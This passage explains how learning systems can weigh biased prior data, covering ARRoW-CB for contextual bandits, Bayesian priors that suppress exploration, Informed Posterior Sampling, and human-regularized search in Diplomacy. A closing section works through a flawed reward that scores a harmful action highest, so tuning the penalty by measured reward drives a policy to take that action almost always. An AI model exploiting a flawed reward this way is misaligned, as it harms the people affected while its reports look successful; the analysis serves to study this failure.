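2·√(ln t / m) ≥ Δ/2, which means t ≥ exp(Δ²·m / 16)

With 16/Δ³ labels, the wait is therefore at least exp(1/Δ) rounds. A learner that ignored the labels would lose only about 1/Δ in total, up to a logarithmic factor.

For example, with Δ = 0.1 and 16,000 labels, the formula gives a wait of at least 22,000 rounds, but the actual wait is about 780,000 because option 1 has an allowance too. By then the learner has lost 780,000 × 0.05 = 39,000, while UCB without the labels would have lost at most about 1,100 in the same time. With only 1,000 labels, the wait would have been about 1,000 rounds, so 16 times as many labels make the wait roughly 750 times as long.

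Confidence intervals fail here because they measure sampling error, not bias. After 1,000 rounds, the learner estimates the cost of option 2 at 0.55 ± 0.04, but the true cost is 0.45. The interval is narrow because the estimate is based on 16,000 labels. New feedback doesn't correct the estimate, because all of it concerns option 1.

Each label in these old data gives the cost of every option, whereas a demonstration only shows which option someone took. Zhang and colleagues do consider an expert who can only identify the lowest-cost action, which then gets a cost of 0 while all the others get 1. With the records in the ten-action example, this rule would give A an average cost of 0.1 and B an average cost of 0.999, close to the maximum, even though nobody had judged B.

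### Letting new results choose the weight

The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues propose, ARRoW-CB, lets new feedback decide how much the old labels count. It works on contextual bandits, in which the learner sees a situation before each choice and then learns the cost of the chosen action only. In each round, it does the following:

1. It trains a policy for each of several weights w between 0 and 1. Each policy minimises w times its estimated cost on the new feedback plus (1 − w) times its cost on the old labels.
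2. It picks the weight whose policies would have had the lowest cost on the new feedback so far. It judges each policy on rounds that the policy's training did not include.
3. It follows the policy for that weight with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise takes an action uniformly at random.
4. It divides the observed cost by the probability of the action it took, which corrects for trying some actions much more often than others.

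With two options and ε = 0.0125, the less favoured option comes up about once in 160 rounds, so each observation of it must count as 160. The resulting estimates are right on average but noisy. In the example above, it would take about 50,000 rounds for the gap of 0.05 to reach two standard errors, which is slow but much faster than waiting 780,000 rounds for a first try.

#### The guarantee

Regret is the extra cost a learner pays compared with the best available policy. Let n be the number of rounds, K the number of actions, |Π| the number of possible policies and |W| the number of weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average regret per round is at most

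ε + 3·√(ln(8n|Π|/δ) / n) + 32·√(K·ln(8n|W|/δ) / (n·ε)) + min over w of (ln(e·n)/n)·Σ G_t(w)

The first term is the cost of random exploration, the second allows for chance, and the third is the price of having to choose a weight. The last is the error under the best weight on the list. If the labels distort comparisons between policies by at most Δ but otherwise preserve the differences in cost, then

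G_t(w) = ((1 − w)·m·Δ + 2·V_t(w)) / (w·t + (1 − w)·m)

where V_t(w) is an allowance for noise. A smaller w brings in more data but also more of the bias. At w = 1, the labels drop out and so does Δ. So if the list includes w = 1, the learner does about as well as one that never saw the labels, apart from the price of choosing. Setting ε in proportion to n^(−1/3) keeps total regret to the order of n^(2/3), even if the labels are worthless. (The paper prints that exponent as −2/3, which doesn't balance the terms.)

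The guarantee is too loose to be useful for problems of ordinary size. With two actions, eight weights, 100,000 rounds, ε = 0.0125 and δ = 0.05, its third term alone is about 5.5, even though average regret can't exceed 1.

#### The tests

The experiments are more informative. Zhang and colleagues turned 524 classification datasets into bandit problems, in which the learner guesses an item's class and finds out only whether the guess was right. They gave it a small set of labelled examples to start with and corrupted those labels in various ways:

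- When the labels were correct, a policy trained on them alone, with no exploration, did best. ARRoW-CB beat the rest.
- When a quarter of the labels switched to the dataset's most common class, as a lazy annotator might do, ARRoW-CB beat every other method. It also did so when a quarter switched to the next class on the list.
- When every label switched to the next class on the list, ignoring the labels was best. ARRoW-CB was slightly worse, and the gap narrowed when ε rose from 0.0125 to 0.1.

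Other methods won particular conditions, but only ARRoW-CB was best or close to it in all of them. Choosing among eight weights also worked better than choosing one source or the other, so partial trust helped. However, the researchers picked the best learning rate for each method on each dataset after seeing the results, which overstates how well all the methods perform. The corruption was also artificial and did not come from human annotators' mistakes.

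### A Bayesian learner with a bad prior

A Bayesian learner represents its trust in the old data as a probability and updates that probability by Bayes' rule. It can still have the problem, because the update needs evidence and the prior determines which evidence the learner collects.

Suppose the learner knows that A pays 0.6. It thinks B always pays either 1.0 or nothing, and gives the first possibility a probability of p. One try would settle the question. Trying B first costs 0.6 − p on average, and brings an expected gain of 0.4·p in each of the remaining N − 1 rounds. So trying B is worthwhile only if

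N > 1.5·(1 − p) / p

With p = 0.001, that is about 1,500 rounds, and with p = one in a million, it is 1.5 million. If the task is shorter than that, the best plan given the learner's beliefs is never to try B. Its results with A give it no information about B, so p never changes, and the learner never finds the better option even though its reasoning is correct.

Thompson sampling, a popular method that picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, occasionally tries B, but if p is 0.001, there is a 37% chance that it never tries B in 1,000 rounds. If p is one in a million, that chance is 99.9%.

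Noisy results make the correction less reliable. Suppose instead that B succeeds 90% of the time if it is good and 30% if it is poor, and that it is in fact good. The first try comes after about 1,000 rounds on average. A success triples the odds that B is good and cuts the average wait for the next try to about 333 rounds. A failure divides the odds by seven and lengthens the wait to about 7,000. The average next wait is 0.9 × 333 + 0.1 × 7,000, or about 1,000 rounds again. Nine learners in ten speed up after the first try, but the tenth may take extremely long to try B again. If p is exactly zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero, because it updates the prior odds by multiplying them.

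An action prior also doesn't record how sure the demonstrators were, which a Bayesian learner needs to know. If people choose B once in 1,000 times, they may know that B is bad, or they may never have thought about it. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, illustrate the difference with a fair coin and a coin that always lands on the same side, though nobody knows which side. The prediction for the next toss is the same for both coins, but tossing the second coin once reveals how it will always land, while tossing the fair coin reveals nothing about later tosses. A learner that looks only one outcome ahead can't tell which coin is worth testing, so Cai and colleagues have a model generate whole sequences of future outcomes and choose actions based on them.

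The model's prediction error on past data provably controls the learner's average regret. This is reassuring for a prior learned from many similar tasks, but an average can hide a rare and serious failure. Suppose B is the better option in 1% of tasks and the model assigns this a probability of 0.1%. The mistake adds only about 0.014 nats to the average prediction loss, but in a short task where B is better, the learner will almost never try it.

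### Modelling how good the demonstrators were

*Informed Posterior Sampling* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) has the learner estimate the demonstrators' competence as well as the value of each action, meaning the long-run reward it leads to. It assumes that a demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(b × value), where b represents competence. A demonstrator acts at random if b = 0 and always picks the best action if b is very large. The learner looks for action values and a b that together explain the demonstrations and the rewards it has received since. It repeatedly fits slightly altered copies of the data and acts on each fit for a while, which makes it explore roughly as Thompson sampling does.

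In theory, the regret over T steps grows at most in proportion to √(ε·T), apart from logarithms and a constant, where ε is the probability that the first policy the learner samples isn't the best one. Demonstrations that make ε 100 times smaller reduce this term tenfold. But the bound is an average over worlds drawn from the learner's prior, and it assumes that the model of the demonstrator is correct, so it guarantees nothing if the prior or that model is wrong.

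The model allows for random mistakes but not for shared ones. In the ten-action example, people chose A 900 times as often as B, so under the formula A's value must exceed B's by ln(900)/b, or about 6.8/b. If everyone preferred A by mistake, the learner would still treat their choices as strong evidence that A is better, and only later rewards could correct the error.

Tang and colleagues tested what happens when the model of the demonstrator is wrong. One of their tasks, RiverSwim, is a chain of 50 states with a tiny reward at one end and a large reward at the other that takes persistent effort to reach. The learner received 500 recorded steps from simulated experts. The table compares its regret after 100,000 steps of its own with that of two methods that used the same records as ordinary experience, without a model of the expert. Without demonstrations, the basic learner's regret was 38,558.

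| Expert | With expert model | Same learner, no expert model | Another algorithm (IMED-RL), no expert model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model assumes | 137 | 38,726 | 1,134 |
| Care varies between states | 5,978 | 38,544 | 8,342 |
| Wrong about the values | 2,338 | 38,745 | 1,114 |
| Both | 8,993 | 38,605 | 13,859 |
| Wrong values, acts at random 20% of the time | 1,793 | 38,658 | 2,878 |
| Three experts, start of each recording | 5,051 | 39,335 | 37,837 |
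| Three experts, steps picked at random | 38,532 | 38,538 | 1,171 |

An imperfect model of the expert was usually far better than none. Excluding the first and last rows and their equivalents in two other tasks leaves 15 comparisons. The method beat the same learner without an expert model in all 15, and beat IMED-RL in nine.

But the last two rows use the same three experts and differ only in which steps the learner saw. With steps picked at random, the method did no better than learning without demonstrations, while IMED-RL did much better than before. The reason is unclear, and this sensitivity to sampling makes the method hard to rely on where nobody controls how the records were sampled. Too few records can also hurt. In a separate test with slightly different settings, regret was 42,813 with 100 steps from a good expert and 206 with 300 steps.

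These experiments used simulated worlds with at most 200 states. The "wrong" experts had random errors in their values, a milder fault than a shared error that leads them all away from the best action.

### When the partners are human

In the examples so far, departing from what people do is good whenever it brings more reward. But in a task shared with people, the reward depends on what they expect. Suppose two drivers meet at a junction and can follow either of two conventions. Each convention works perfectly if both drivers use it, and people follow the first 95% of the time. A system that practises only with copies of itself could settle on the second and never have an accident in training. Among people, it would match the other driver 5% of the time.

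*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players write their orders at the same time, and winning almost always requires cooperation. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from their moves.

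Their method, piKL, uses a policy cloned from human games as the prior π0. On each turn, it draws up to 30 likely moves for each player from that policy. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates how well each combination of moves would turn out. The program then plays the turn against itself many times in its head, so to speak, and updates each player's policy on every repetition t:

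π_t(a) ∝ exp( (Q(a) + β·ln π0(a)) / (κ + β) )

Q(a) is the average reward that action a would have earned against the others' moves so far, and κ is a temperature that shrinks towards zero. When κ is negligible, the expression becomes π0(a)·exp(Q(a)/β), the usual solution under a KL penalty. Here, though, Q keeps changing because the other players are adjusting too.

#### Strength and human likeness

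A larger β makes piKL's play more human, but not always weaker. At β = 0.1, piKL predicted people's moves about as well as the cloned policy and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. At β = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search with no penalty and also predicted people's moves better.

Jacob and colleagues found something similar in chess and Go, where they used ordinary tree search with a human prior. A larger constant c in the search formula keeps the search closer to the prior. The table gives the percentage of human moves that each version predicted correctly:

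| | Prior alone | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, players rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go, professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Some of these settings also won over 90% of games against the prior alone. This is probably because good players plan ahead and a cloned policy doesn't, which makes the clone a biased copy of the people it imitates. A moderate amount of search corrects that bias, but too much produces moves that people wouldn't find.

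#### A range of penalty strengths

A single β treats all players as equally skilled. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) replaced it with a probability distribution in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. On each repetition, the program draws every player's β at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, so it prepares for opponents who range from close copies of the human clone to near-optimal players. It then chooses its own move with β = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses a larger value to make its openings more varied and more human. The researchers combined this method with self-play training to produce two versions of an agent called Diplodocus.

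In a 200-game tournament, each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. An average player would score 14.3%.

| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

DORA learned entirely by playing itself. An earlier version was superhuman in two-player Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with, but DORA scored slightly below average in games with six people. In Go, by contrast, AlphaGo Zero did better without human games. BRBot trained against opponents that always played exactly like the human clone, so it could learn to exploit blunders that real people make less often. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament is too small to separate BRBot from Diplodocus confidently, though the gap between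 Diplodocus and DORA is clearer.

Starting from human play wasn't enough. In games among programs, an agent that began with the human clone and trained by self-play without the penalty scored 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. Its predictions of human moves also got worse as training continued. The penalty stops this drift because it applies throughout training.

#### The moves that never reach the search

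piKL's penalty affects only the moves on the list of 30. A Diplomacy unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with five units has about 12 million possible moves. If the human model leaves an excellent move off the list, piKL can't choose it, whatever the value of β. The network that evaluates the moves also learned from human games, so it may underrate some of the same moves.

Diplodocus instead draws its candidates from a network trained by self-play, and uses the human clone only for the penalty. At β = 0.0001, that penalty limits its play much less than the list of candidates does. The penalty for always playing a move with a prior probability of one in a million is only 0.0014, on a scale where a complete win is worth 1. At β = 0.1, it would be 1.4, more than the value of a win.

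### Changing the penalty during training

Diplodocus uses several penalty strengths, all fixed in advance. Other methods adjust the strength during training. A common rule sets a target for the KL divergence between the policy and the prior, then raises the penalty strength β when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below.

This keeps training stable, but it doesn't measure how good the demonstrations are, because the developers' target sets how far the policy moves, whatever the rewards are. With a target of 1 nat in the ten-action example, the rule would settle at β ≈ 0.073 and give B a probability of about 21%. If B's advantage over A were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the rule would settle at half that β, and B would still get about 21%.

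Two methods discussed earlier reduce the prior's influence in response to what happens in training. NVIDIA's 2025 recipe for language models replaces the reference policy when the KL penalty has begun to dominate and learning has stalled. Each reset weakens the pull of the original prior. SOOPER, the 2026 method for robots by Wendl and colleagues, has no KL penalty. It hands control to the prior less often as the uncertainty about costs in its model of the surroundings falls. Neither method directly compares the demonstrators' choices with better alternatives, though both give the system more chances to find such alternatives.

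A more direct approach would apply the idea behind ARRoW-CB to β itself, by training policies with several values of β and using fresh feedback to choose among them. In the ten-action example, the policy trained with β = 0.1 earns an average reward of 0.62 and the one trained with β = 0.02 earns almost 1.0, so feedback would quickly show that the weaker penalty is better. If A had been the best action, both policies would have earned about the same, and there would have been no reason to depart from the prior. The drawback is that each value of β needs its own training run and trials.

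### What feedback can't repair

Choosing β by feedback works only if the feedback is right. Suppose again that one of the eight minor actions is harmful and the flawed reward gives it 1.1. At β = 0.1, the trained policy takes the harmful action 66% of the time and earns a measured reward of 0.94. At β = 0.02, it takes that action 99.9% of the time and earns 1.10. Choosing the β with the higher measured reward therefore weakens the penalty, and the system relies less on the demonstrations where they were limiting the harm.

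Zhang and colleagues treat separately the case where the expert's labels are the truth and the feedback is an imperfect substitute. Their example is translation, where professional translators know what is correct and users only report how satisfied they are. The learner chooses the weight by testing each policy on expert labels held out of training. It also averages each source separately, so that a growing number of user ratings can't outweigh a fixed number of labels. The guarantee for this version includes an error term that depends on the number of expert labels and doesn't shrink as feedback accumulates. The experiments don't cover this case. In either version, the developers have to specify which source is the truth.

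A learner also can't learn from feedback about an action it never takes, unless it can generalize from similar actions. Random exploration can reach such an action, but it takes catastrophic actions just as often. Executing a uniformly mixed policy has the same problem.

The theory behind *Informed Posterior Sampling* avoids the issue by assuming that the learner can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption holds in RiverSwim, where the swimmer can always turn round, but not for a robot that can break its arm and can't repair it.
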